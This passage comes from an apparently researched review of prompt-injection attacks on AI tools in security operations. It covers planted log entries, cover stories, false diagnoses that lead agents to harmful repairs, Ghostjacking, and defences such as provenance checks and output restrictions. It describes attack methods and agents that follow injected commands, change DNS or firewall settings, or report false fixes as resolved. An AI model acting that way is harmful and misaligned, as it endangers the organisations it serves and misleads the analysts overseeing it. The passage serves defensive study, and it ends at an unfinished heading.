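A rate of zero can therefore have two different causes. The researchers found both when they varied the number of log entries and the form of the planted text. They used a single planted entry, several repeated ones, or a single entry disguised with security terms that an analyst might search for. The table shows the average success rate across the five models, with 250 trials in each cell.

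| Log entries | Single planted entry | Repeated entries | Disguised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% (model always saw the text) | 14.0% | 0% (model never saw the text) |
| 100 | 0% (model never saw the text) | 1.2% | 0% (model always saw the text) |

When the researchers planted one ordinary entry among 100, the software never retrieved it, so the zero success rate does not show whether the models would have obeyed it. The software did retrieve a disguised entry every time at the same ratio, and no model complied, so the models resisted that attack, at least in the form the researchers tested.

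The models also differed widely around the 60.4% average. With one planted entry among ten, Qwen followed the instruction every time and Mistral 90% of the time, so the other three averaged about 37%. Phi-3 Mini had the lowest overall rate, 2.4% across all nine conditions. The researchers warn against choosing a model for its low rate, because a weak model may ignore planted instructions only because it follows instructions badly in general.

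Among ten entries, repeating the attack text cut its success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%. The software retrieved the repeated text every time, so the drop came from how the models responded to it. The researchers guess that a repeated message looks like the usual noise in a log. Testing only the retrieval step would have suggested that repetition made the attack more reliable.

Small batches are common in practice. A small company may produce few logs, and an analyst who investigates one suspicious address will filter out most other logs. The researchers point out that small teams also have fewer people to check a summary.

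The exact thresholds are less reliable. The software never retrieved the disguised entry from 50 logs but always retrieved it from 100, although a larger batch should make any one entry less likely to be retrieved. Retrieval rates of exactly 0% or 100% suggest that the trials within a condition used the same logs, or nearly the same. If so, 250 trials are effectively one test of retrieval, and another set of 50 logs might give the opposite result.

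The formula also suggests a weakness in splitting text between entries. If the software independently retrieves each of three fragments 80% of the time, all three reach the model only 51% of the time. They may all reach it more often if they come from the same address within the same minute, since software often retrieves such entries together.

Some tools don't use retrieval. The test software in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) cuts a long log into consecutive pieces that fit within 128,000 tokens and gives the model each piece in turn. A planted line will therefore reach the model, but it will be surrounded by far more text than in the ten-entry tests.

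### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The three studies measured different things, so their averages of 83.4%, 26.6% and 16.1% do not show that small open models are the safest choice for a SOC.

| Study | Models | What the model read | What counted as success | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o-mini | One synthetic entry at a time | A benign label, a distorted summary or advice against acting | 26.6% with no defence |
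| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | Entries from a benchmark of 12,847 | Any of four aims, including false alarms and leaks | 83.4% without special defences |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open models | Entries retrieved from batches of 10, 50 or 100 | The attacker's address given as a contact in the summary | 16.1% |

Each average also depends on which conditions the researchers chose to include. With the same models and types of planted text, the Emerging Evaluations Project's overall rate would have been 43% if it had used only batches of ten, and 0.4% if it had used only batches of 100.

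The definitions of success also differ. The Emerging Evaluations Project counts an attack as successful if the summary includes the attacker's email address, even if the rest of the summary is accurate. It would not count a summary that describes a break-in as routine traffic but contains no address, although Pandey and Bhujang would.

Even for labels, researchers define a successful attack differently. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of planted text in malware, reports both a strict and a soft success rate. Lowering a verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious" does not clear the file, but it delays review because analysts usually start with files marked malicious. Pandey and Bhujang counted only benign labels as successes and recorded downgrades separately. Downgrades affected fewer than 8% of entries in every labelling test, so counting them would have changed the results only a little.

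The choice of model alone greatly affects how often the attack succeeds. Across the nine conditions the Emerging Evaluations Project tested, it succeeded 26.4% of the time on Qwen, eleven times the rate for Phi-3 Mini.

In all three studies of labels and summaries, the researchers also planted the text themselves in logs from a test setting, and artificial logs may be too easy to read. GPT-4o-mini missed almost none of Pandey and Bhujang's malicious entries when the planted text was ineffective. By contrast, every approach that Tsegai and colleagues tested on more realistic alerts dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. The simplest approach did best, and having the model review its own answers didn't help.

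On alerts like these, planted text might account for only ten percentage points of a raw 50% error rate. Planted text may also be more effective on the harder alerts. In Pandey and Bhujang's logs, a note about an approved test has to outweigh an obvious SQL injection, but a weaker note may be enough when the model is already uncertain.

### Two posters about working SOC tools

A real SIEM can shorten a field, move its contents elsewhere or drop them before any model reads them. The formula for a working SOC therefore needs another factor:

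P(success) = P(text survives logging) × P(software retrieves it) × P(model follows it)

Pandey and Bhujang inserted the text directly into finished log entries, so it always survived. They acknowledge that processing in a real system could help or hurt the attack.

Seymour, of Salesforce, set out to measure this missing factor for a poster at DEF CON 34 in August 2026. The work catalogues which attacker-written fields survive in a SIEM in actual use, then tests whether text in each field reaches and influences the AI agents connected to it. According to the abstract, the poster also separates realistic effects from theoretical ones, and effective defences from those that only appear effective. Seymour had published no figures by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much the synthetic studies overstate or understate the risk.

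Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, another poster at the conference, examines the reasoning of a triage agent built at Microsoft to represent this type of tool. Wilson changed exactly one piece of evidence in each trial, so any change in the verdict should come from that piece. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict, while the agent's explanation remained coherent. An analyst who reads the explanation to check the verdict may therefore find nothing wrong.

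Wilson recommends that SOCs prioritise monitoring for silently closed alerts, because a false escalation at least leads a person to look at the evidence. The abstract shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates.

### Tests on the leading models of late 2026

GPT-4o-mini and the five small open models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Only one published test appears to cover manipulated triage on a leading model from late 2026. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and an older, cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

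Canale built a simulated company with 200 employees, based on public descriptions of Google's systems. Separate software combined related warning signs into alerts. The model received each alert with up to 25 of its underlying events and some background on the people and machines involved. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data. If it answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

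Both models made serious mistakes before any attacker tried to mislead them. Of 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 and flash-lite closed 31. Gemini 4's mistakes left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no open alert. It also cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3, so a busy SOC might still want to use it.

Canale then added fixed instructions, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or call the activity benign. The added instructions changed the outcome of one case for flash-lite and none for Gemini 4.

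Attackers did better when they adapted the text. Canale had another language model write text for the fields an attacker could control, see whether the alert was closed, and try again if it wasn't. For each model, this table leaves out the alerts that the model closed without planted text.

| Model | Closed with no planted text | Others closed at the first attempt | Others closed after all attempts |
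|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% (eight attempts) |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% (four attempts) |

The successful texts were cover stories for suspicious activity rather than instructions to the AI tool. One presented a debugging program as approved for an urgent repair, another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third cited a ticket number. Instructing the tool to treat every field as data did not stop these attacks, because the tool could follow that instruction and still rely on a false explanation.

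An outsider would rarely see the verdict on an alert, so the test gave the attacker an unusual advantage. This mattered for flash-lite, where most successes came from later attempts, but not for Gemini 4, where every success came at the first attempt. But Canale used a small model with a limited budget as the attacker, and a more capable one might write better stories.

The Gemini 4 result is also statistically weak. Seventeen per cent of 24 alerts is only four, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 36%. The gap between this result and the 68% for false authority on GPT-4o-mini does not show that the newer model is four times safer, because the logs, prompts and attack texts all differ, and Canale excluded the alerts that Gemini 4 closed unaided.

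Crude commands failed to change a label on either GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 4, while plausible claims that the activity was approved worked on both. This pattern carries over between models better than the percentages do. A SOC that tests its tool only with familiar override commands will probably get a reassuring result, whichever model it uses.

Canale also distinguishes closing an alert from hiding an attack, since defenders can still find an intrusion if one of its alerts stays open. If an attacker had an independent 17% chance of closing each of three alerts, the chance of closing all three would be 0.17³, or about 0.5%. The real chance could be much higher, because a story that explains away one alert may explain away the others too.

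In the complete version of Canale's system, the riskiest alerts go straight to a person and the rest go to Gemini 4. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks from this version and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had another alert that the attacker's text did not reach. Seven attacks are too few to show that the design is safe. The simulation also favours the defender, because every system in the simulated company keeps complete logs and the software can connect them.

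Canale tested only verdicts. By early December 2026, nobody had published a test of how planted text affects incident summaries written by a leading late-2026 model, although summaries were the most vulnerable output in Pandey and Bhujang's study. Tests on other tasks give some reason for concern. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition in which people made more than 272,000 attempts to take over AI agents through planted text, and no model was immune. But those attackers wanted an agent to do something harmful without its user noticing, and a model that resists this might still describe a break-in too mildly.

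The missing test would not be expensive, because Pandey and Bhujang's software generates the logs, adds the planted text and scores the answers, and all 48 combinations of text, task and defence come to 9,600 short queries.

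## When the AI tool investigates and acts, 2025 and 2026

Planted text can do more damage when the AI tool is an agent, because it can change which records the agent searches next. If the agent has permission to change systems, the text can also change which computers the agent disconnects or what software it installs.

The attacker doesn't need those permissions, because the agent already has them. Tricking an authorised program into misusing its authority is called a confused-deputy attack. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* applies the term to agents that run IT systems, because an attacker can influence the tickets, chat messages and log entries that guide their decisions.

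### A false diagnosis with a repair attached

Companies use AI agents to diagnose and repair failed websites and services. These agents belong to IT operations rather than security, but they read much the same logs as a SOC's tools. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, August 2025) showed how an outsider can lead such an agent to choose a harmful repair. A later version of the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

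The attacker first examines the target's public pages to learn details such as which web server software it runs, then writes a short message that gives a plausible cause for a fault and a matching fix. In one message, the attacker blamed "page not found" errors on an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a source the attacker controlled.

The attacker gets this message into the logs by causing errors, because programs often record an error together with the input that caused it. The researchers automated this with a tool called AIOpsDoom. It lists the places where the site accepts input, then sends faulty requests with the message in one field after another. It also requests pages that don't exist. On a test social network, 120 requests left 29 log records containing the message. In one case the tool tried to follow a user whose name was the false diagnosis, and the log recorded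 that no user with that name existed.

The same errors can trigger the agent. In the main tests, an alert went off when the site produced more than 100 errors within a minute, so the attacker both causes a real problem and supplies a false explanation for it.

In the researchers' worked example, an agent running on GPT-4o checked several network and memory measurements, then opened the web server's log and found the attacker's message. It gave the message's false cause as its own diagnosis and recommended the attacker's repair. It also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the message had not mentioned, and added it to the diagnosis. A reviewer would see a correct internal detail next to the false explanation and might trust both.

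Pasquini and colleagues tried every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, five times each. The agents chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
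| Harmful repair | Return to a version with known flaws 93%, add the attacker's software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The hotel system was harder to attack because its only usable records held the web addresses of requests. Spaces and punctuation become codes in web addresses, so the attacker's message arrived garbled. GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to detect that the planted entries made no sense, but even GPT-4.1 with the Flash design chose the attacker's repair 82% of the time. When that pair ran on a schedule, without an alert to start it, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials.

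A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. A fully automatic system would then make the repair immediately, but in other systems an engineer would have to approve it first. Both models are also well behind the best available in late 2026.

### False evidence and hidden commands

For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt-injection texts, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They attached the harmful repair to each text and tried each one three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked. The agent recognised the attack and suggested countermeasures in just over half the trials, and it ignored the text in most of the others.

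An agent must abandon its task to follow a command of this kind, but a false diagnosis seems to complete the task, because the agent is looking for a cause and a repair and the log appears to contain both. The researchers call the technique "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that satisfy the stated goal without doing the real work. Cover stories similarly worked better than crude commands in tests on triage labels.

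The comparison puts commands at somewhat of a disadvantage, though, because several of the ten texts had nothing to do with IT. One came from a supposed student with a thesis due the next day, and another from a customer with a late order. The false diagnosis fitted the server and the fault, and it also told the reader what to install. Stock commands failed against these agents, but a command written to fit the situation might do better.

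Filters that look for planted instructions missed most of the false diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on harmless text.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and found a likely reason why filters miss planted instructions. Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one. All three caught the same texts once Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps and service names apparently make an instruction look like a routine log entry. Shah reported the gap to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover ways around its AI safety filters.

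### Removing everything a visitor wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, hides all text that a visitor could have written, without judging whether it is malicious.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack tool against their own application, with a harmless marker word in place of the message. An attacker could write to any part of the logs where the marker appears. A language model then produces a template for each type of log entry to separate the visitor's words from the rest.

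When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's words with a label such as "User#12". The same words always get the same label, so the agent can still trace fifty errors to one username. Human staff can still read the original.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With these in place, every attack failed. The researchers then tested whether the agent could still do its job by running it three times on each of 12 tasks involving ordinary faults. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

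The defence can fail if the setup misses a field, or if a program writes log messages with no regular structure. The researchers recommend that a person check the templates. An attacker who reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool, avoids the filter.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI-run SOCs as well, but their defence will be harder to transfer. In their tests, the agent could diagnose faults such as a wrongly set port or a missing database user without reading anything a visitor had written, whereas in a SOC the visitor's text is often the evidence. AIOpsShield would remove the forged staff note from the bedding shop's log, but it would also remove the web address with the SQL fragment. A conventional detector could check the address first and pass on only its result, but then the agent would have no information about the request beyond that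 result.

### Forensic agents and the wording of the request

After a break-in, investigators search the affected computers for traces of what the attacker did. Nakajima connected a language model agent to Velociraptor, a program that collects such evidence. In this scenario, the attacker already controls a Windows computer. Nakajima planted text where the agent would find it, either in the settings of a scheduled task or in a web server's reply that the agent received while checking a suspicious connection.

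The planted text began with punctuation that imitated the end of Velociraptor's output. The rest was a fake urgent message from a security administrator that specified the answer the AI tool should give. Nakajima combined forged structure, false authority and override commands, which Pandey and Bhujang had tested separately.

One version was meant to hide the attack by making the agent report that it had found no threat. Another misdirected the investigation by making the agent report a genuine Microsoft Edge update task as malicious, with invented reasons. This could send investigators after the wrong thing or lead them to stop early. Nakajima also showed that planted text could make the agent use its high privileges against the computers it was examining. Limiting those privileges prevents this abuse but not the false reports, which require no special permission.

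Nakajima measured success only for hiding, in 800 trials. Four models each received four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each.

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

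The analyst chooses this wording, so the defender controls a factor that moved one model from 0% to 100%. An analyst who asks for a quick one-sentence impression may get a much less reliable answer than a colleague who uses a standard form. However, on three of the four models the attack worked less often with the casual request than with the brief review, so the pattern isn't perfectly regular.

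Nakajima credits the strict format, in which the model had to fill in fixed fields and so had less room to repeat the attacker's answer. That may be right, but the strict request also told the model to look for particular signs, such as odd file paths, and included a sample answer that marked the computer as suspicious. A model that relied on the sample would resist the attack but might also mark clean computers as suspicious, which Nakajima did not test. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, restricting the output made false claims of authority more effective against labels. A strict format is easy to add and worth trying, but a SOC should test it on its own tool before relying on it.

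These trials also show that a command can work when it fits the situation. Qwen3-235B followed the command almost every time unless the request was strict.

### Commands copied from cloud logs

Shah's agents could read records from Amazon's cloud and issue commands to it, but the test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. In April 2026 Shah tested eight models on 32 planted texts under two sets of instructions. Shah ran each text five times, which made 160 trials for each model under each set. The "active" instructions invited the agent to investigate and fix problems, while the "passive" ones told it to report its findings without fixing anything.

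Ten harmless records served as a comparison. Some described repairs that staff had already completed, to see whether a model would repeat them.

| Model | Active: issued the planted command | Active: issued any dangerous command | Active: dangerous command on harmless records | Passive: issued the planted command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
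| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first column counts only trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. By that measure, Sonnet 4.6 was never hijacked. It detected the planted text in 115 of 160 trials. But in 31 trials it issued a different dangerous command, which it never did on the harmless records, so the attack text seems to have influenced it even though it didn't issue the planted command.

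Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as it did under attack, so most of its 15.6% rate may be its ordinary behaviour. Llama would be a poor choice for this job even if nobody attacked it. Shah identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of text patterns, so all these comparisons are rough.

Models sometimes helped with an attack even after recognising it. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a planted command suspicious and removed the address the command would have sent data to. It still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. GPT-4o resisted one obvious override in all five trials, but it followed an instruction in another text that cited a made-up procedure number, also in all five trials.

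Telling the agent not to carry out fixes helped every model except Sonnet, which was already at zero. But the agent still writes a report, and Shah did not check whether those reports recommended the planted command. Pasquini and colleagues' results suggest that some would, and an engineer might then run the command.

### From zero to nine times out of ten

Four months later, in August 2026, the security company Tenet presented an attack called Ghostjacking at DEF CON, with a very different result for Sonnet 4.6. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on that model.

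The attacker sends a request designed to be blocked by a firewall from Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for other organisations. The firewall logs the request, including a browser name that imitates a security scanner's finding. Later, someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests. To fix the supposed finding, the agent changes the organisation's DNS settings, which can send its web visitors and email to the attacker. The agent then reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

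The two results are compatible because Shah used a fixed set of texts and a simple agent, while Tenet attacked a different agent with text written for one particular setup. Tenet also describes using one AI agent to develop an attack on another, learning from each refusal what wording the target might accept. If no attack on a fixed list succeeds against a model, that is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who can keep revising.

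Tenet sells protection against attacks like this, and some coverage overstated its findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That is roughly the share that use Cloudflare or Datadog, another of the services Tenet studied, but a company can use either without giving an agent permission to change anything. SC Media more usefully reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup.

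In another demonstration, the planted text passed through two agents. Seer, an agent belonging to the error-tracking service Sentry, read a fake error report and repeated the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent treated this finding as reliable and ran the attacker's code. Like the word "approved" in the bedding shop's summary, the fix no longer showed where it had come from, but here the next reader was a program that could act on it immediately.

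The nearest thing to real-world evidence is an earlier attack on coding assistants. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet reported that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran its harmless test code. These were developers' tools rather than SOC agents, but they had a similar combination of access. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), argues that when one agent can both read security logs and change live systems, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

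### Agents that act before they check

Some agents already act too readily, so an attacker may not need complete control of an agent to cause a false response. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated break-ins in which an agent could isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts while the attack continued. Four models each handled 40 incidents, which lasted up to 15 steps and contained planted text.

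| Model | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action | Followed obvious planted text | Followed planted text that fitted the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 4.1 | 0% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | 9.0 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | 8.6 | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 10.6 | 0% | 20% |

When the models took action, they identified the real threat but often acted against innocent targets as well. Depending on the model, 46% to 62% of actions came before the agent had fetched any trusted evidence about the target.

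Barnes counted an agent as following planted text if its action named something from that text, such as a domain. Wrong actions were far more common than actions that met this test, so most of them probably had another cause. But every incident contained planted text, so nobody can say how many mistakes the models would have made without it.

The scoring also gave no penalty for failing to act, so an agent that never did anything would have had no wrong actions. A SOC can therefore learn about false responses from the study, but very little about hidden attacks.

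### Allowing only values from trusted fields

For an agent that can act, the chance of harm has two parts:

P(harmful action) = P(agent proposes it) × P(system carries it out)

Better models and filters reduce the first factor. A 2026 case study by Nguyen examines the second, in a working security platform where a language model's decisions led directly to firewall changes. Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking". The attacker has no access to the SOC and only has to produce activity on a monitored computer, which any intrusion does.

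Nguyen's defence checks the provenance, or origin, of each piece of information. Every argument of a privileged action, such as the address to block, must come from a trusted field that software extracted from the log. The system rejects a value that appears only in the model's reasoning, because planted text may have put it there.

Without defences, attackers hijacked the system in three of eight scenarios. In one of these, they made the SOC block its own network gateway, which connects the network to the outside. With the full defence, no hijack succeeded in any of the eight scenarios.

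The test covered only eight scenarios, with one model and one installation. If the defence had no effect and each of the three hijacks was equally likely with or without it, all three would still have occurred without it one time in eight. No hijacks occurred in the eight scenarios with the defence, but a standard 95% confidence interval for that hijack rate extends to 37%. The stronger argument for the rule is that a program can enforce it no matter how persuasive the planted text is.

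A trusted field can still contain a false value. The systems that sent complaints about Tor's relays in 2024 correctly recorded the source address on the traffic, but the attacker had forged it. If a SOC treats that field as trusted, forged traffic could make it block an innocent party, because the check would allow the block.

*AGATE* (2026) describes another defence based on provenance and identifies two further problems from the defence's failures. An agent may rewrite a value before using it, in which case a check that matches content can no longer trace the value to its source. An agent may also have a good reason to reuse untrusted content. For example, if an intruder's command contains the address of a malicious website, the SOC may want to block that address, although the attacker wrote it.

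Other rules limit the damage regardless of where a value came from. Agent-Lock, a 2026 design by Addington, caps how many computers and accounts a SOC agent may affect within a given time. It also checks that a planned series of actions would not cut off the organisation's login systems or the SOC's own telemetry. A rule like this could protect the gateway even if the agent took its address from a trusted field.

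These checks on actions don't help when the attacker wants the agent to do nothing. If an agent treats the forged staff note in the bedding shop's log as real, it closes the alert and proposes no block, so there is no address to trace or action to limit.

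## Technical safeguards and the human reviewer

Experiments on labels, summaries and agents have led to a dispute about how far to trust these tools. Some argue that several layers of technical safeguards can make an AI tool safe enough to close alerts by itself. Others argue that a person must always check the verdicts of a model that reads an attacker's text. This assumes that the person will notice a wrong verdict, which experiments with security analysts give reasons to doubt.

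### The case for letting the tool decide

Without AI triage, many alerts would get no verdict. Fuchs reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep up with their alerts. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual triage time at one to five minutes per alert. At three minutes each, 3,000 alerts a day would take 150 hours of work each day, or about 19 eight-hour shifts.

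Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which reviewers recognise 90% of real attacks. When they can check only 12% of the alerts, the organisation detects 97.1% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When they check every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection also falls to 88.5%, because reviewers wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they see. These inputs are assumptions, but any reviewer who can only reject alerts will lower detection by wrongly dismissing some real attacks.

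In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), of Microsoft, describes a trial of a Microsoft tool that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. In normal use, the tool closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono calculated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute this way, with 83% of the gain coming from the shorter queue. The 6.5 figure assumes that the tool makes no mistakes. With a less accurate tool and more malicious emails, analysts would still find 3.1 times as many per minute.

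Supporters can add that no single safeguard has to be perfect. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. But safeguards often fail together, because one convincing cover story may get past more than one.

### The case against giving it the final word

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite for digital forensics in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. Investigators have to read material that the suspect controlled, so the usual advice to keep untrusted text away from a model doesn't help them. Many defences look for planted instructions, so they can miss a false claim that contains none. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a test instruction and checks whether the incoming text makes the model abandon it. A note that falsely describes an attack as routine maintenance might not affect that test.

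A commercial forensic product uses the same prompts for every customer, so an attacker who obtains a copy can also test different wordings in advance until one works. The attacker needs the same version that the investigators use, but no contact with them.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) shows how much attackers can gain by practising against a defence. Its experiments used general-purpose agents rather than SOC tools. A language model played the attacker, writing false notes to convince an agent that it had already completed a safety check. The attacker knew which signals a text filter looked for, and learned after each attempt whether the filter or the agent had stopped it. On every model, the attack succeeded as often with the filter as without it.

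False claims don't always work, though. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Those models could check the code itself for flaws, whereas a model that reads a log line usually has no comparable way to check whether somebody approved a test.

### What each safeguard does with a forged note

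Putting markers around text from outsiders, or warning the model not to trust it, can work well against planted instructions. Kim, Kim and Min (2026) wrote 300 artificial messages of the kind found on a suspect's phone and made 9,000 versions with planted instructions. GPT-4o returned the attacker's chosen label in 31.3% of cases. A warning that the evidence was untrusted cut this to 0.6%, with no loss of accuracy on the clean messages.

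Marking helps less against the bedding shop's forged note because the note, like Canale's cover stories, can work without the model obeying it. An attacker who knows the markers may also imitate them, although software can prevent this by generating a new random marker for each request.

A filter can reject values of the wrong type as well as remove suspicious phrases. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for unexpected fields, overlong values and text where a yes-or-no answer belongs. These checks would stop a sentence in the status-code field, but they are much weaker for browser names, which may contain almost any text. Zhang and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed whatever the defence, so they also want a record of where each piece of text came from for investigators to use afterwards.

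**Restricting the output.** If the model can return only a fixed set of values, an attacker can't use it to deliver a phishing link or an invented command. But "benign" has to be one of those values, so an attacker can still try to get a malicious alert labelled benign. If the output is a form, it also needs an explicit "unknown" option. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) warn that a model with ten fields to fill and evidence for only six will produce ten plausible values.

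One safeguard is to have a model with no permissions read the attacker's text. It passes a few fixed values to a second model or an ordinary program, which makes the decision without seeing the text. In the bedding shop, the first model might report only that the address contains an SQL fragment, leaving out the forged note. But if the first model may also answer whether the activity was approved, it passes on the note's false claim as a "yes". The designer therefore has to limit which questions the first model answers, as well as the format of its answers.

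Manivannan and Alharthi apply part of this idea to cloud logs. Their software groups related events using only fields that the cloud provider writes. The full design would also shorten and isolate the visitor's text before a model reads it, but they say their prototype does not do this yet. The prototype reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions completely, but this result does not show how it would handle planted text.

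**Requiring machine-written evidence.** Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model name the fields it relied on whenever it judges an alert benign, and that it advise taking no action only when a program can check the evidence. Under a strict version of this rule, the shop's tool could not rely on the browser name. It would have to cite, for example, an entry in the shop's own test schedule for that address and hour. A program would look for the entry and keep the alert open if there was none.

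They did not test this rule. The nearest evidence comes from *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. Its defence ignores claims in the notes and checks a record of the steps the agent carried out. None of the 300 reworded forgeries tried on each model succeeded, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 1.3%. A schedule or an execution record is only as reliable as the access controls around it, and machine-written fields can hold forged values, as the source addresses did in the attack on Tor.

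Models are also poor at citing evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models reconstructed intrusions to investigate in *APTInvestBench*. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could support, but their formal citations supported only 25.0%. If they cite evidence for benign verdicts equally badly, a strict rule will leave many harmless alerts open. Leaving them open is safe, but reviewing them will take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

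### Why a strict format worked in one test and failed in another

Two results on restricted output seem to conflict. Nakajima found that a strict output format cut the success rate of attacks on a forensic agent to zero on three models and to 12% on a fourth. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, a false claim of authority still changed 33% of labels when the model could return only a few fixed answers.

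| | Nakajima | Pandey and Bhujang |
|---|---|---|
| What the restriction controlled | The steps of the task, the signs to look for, and a form with a verdict, reasons and indicators | The final answer only |
| When it applied | In the request, before the model read the evidence | After the model had read the evidence and answered |
| What the planted text sought | A set sentence reporting that there was no threat | A "benign" label |
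| How well that fitted the permitted output | Badly, because the form had no place for the sentence | Perfectly, because "benign" was a permitted label |

The last row probably explains much of the difference. A format can only block answers that don't fit it, so a wrong answer that fits still gets through. When Nakajima's analyst asked for a quick impression, the attacker's sentence was a complete answer that the model could copy. With the strict form, the model would have had to turn that sentence into a negative verdict and leave the lists of reasons and indicators empty. Pandey and Bhujang's model only had to choose the wrong item from a list, which its format allowed.

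The timing of a safeguard also matters. Nakajima's request directed the model to examine file paths and privileges before it processed the planted text, whereas Pandey and Bhujang's software tidied up the answer after the false claim had influenced it.

Kim and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their tool also had to fill in fixed fields for suspicion, risk and type of issue, but the attacks still worked 31.3% of the time on average. Attempts to make a normal message look suspicious worked in 54.1% of cases, while attempts to make a suspicious message look normal worked in only 8.5%.

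The 33% figure may also be partly due to the choice of model, and might be lower with a better one. Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o-mini, which did badly in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) even without an attacker. It classified 75% of alerts correctly in one collection and 51.4% in another. Most of its errors were harmless alerts that it took for real threats, whereas GPT-5 recognised almost all the false alarms.

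Nobody has tested the parts of Nakajima's request separately, so the near-zero result could be due to the steps, the form or the sample answer. A harder test would keep the request unchanged and have the attacker plant a completed copy of the form. Until someone runs that test, the result applies only to an attacker who did not know what the form looked like.

### When analysts see a wrong verdict

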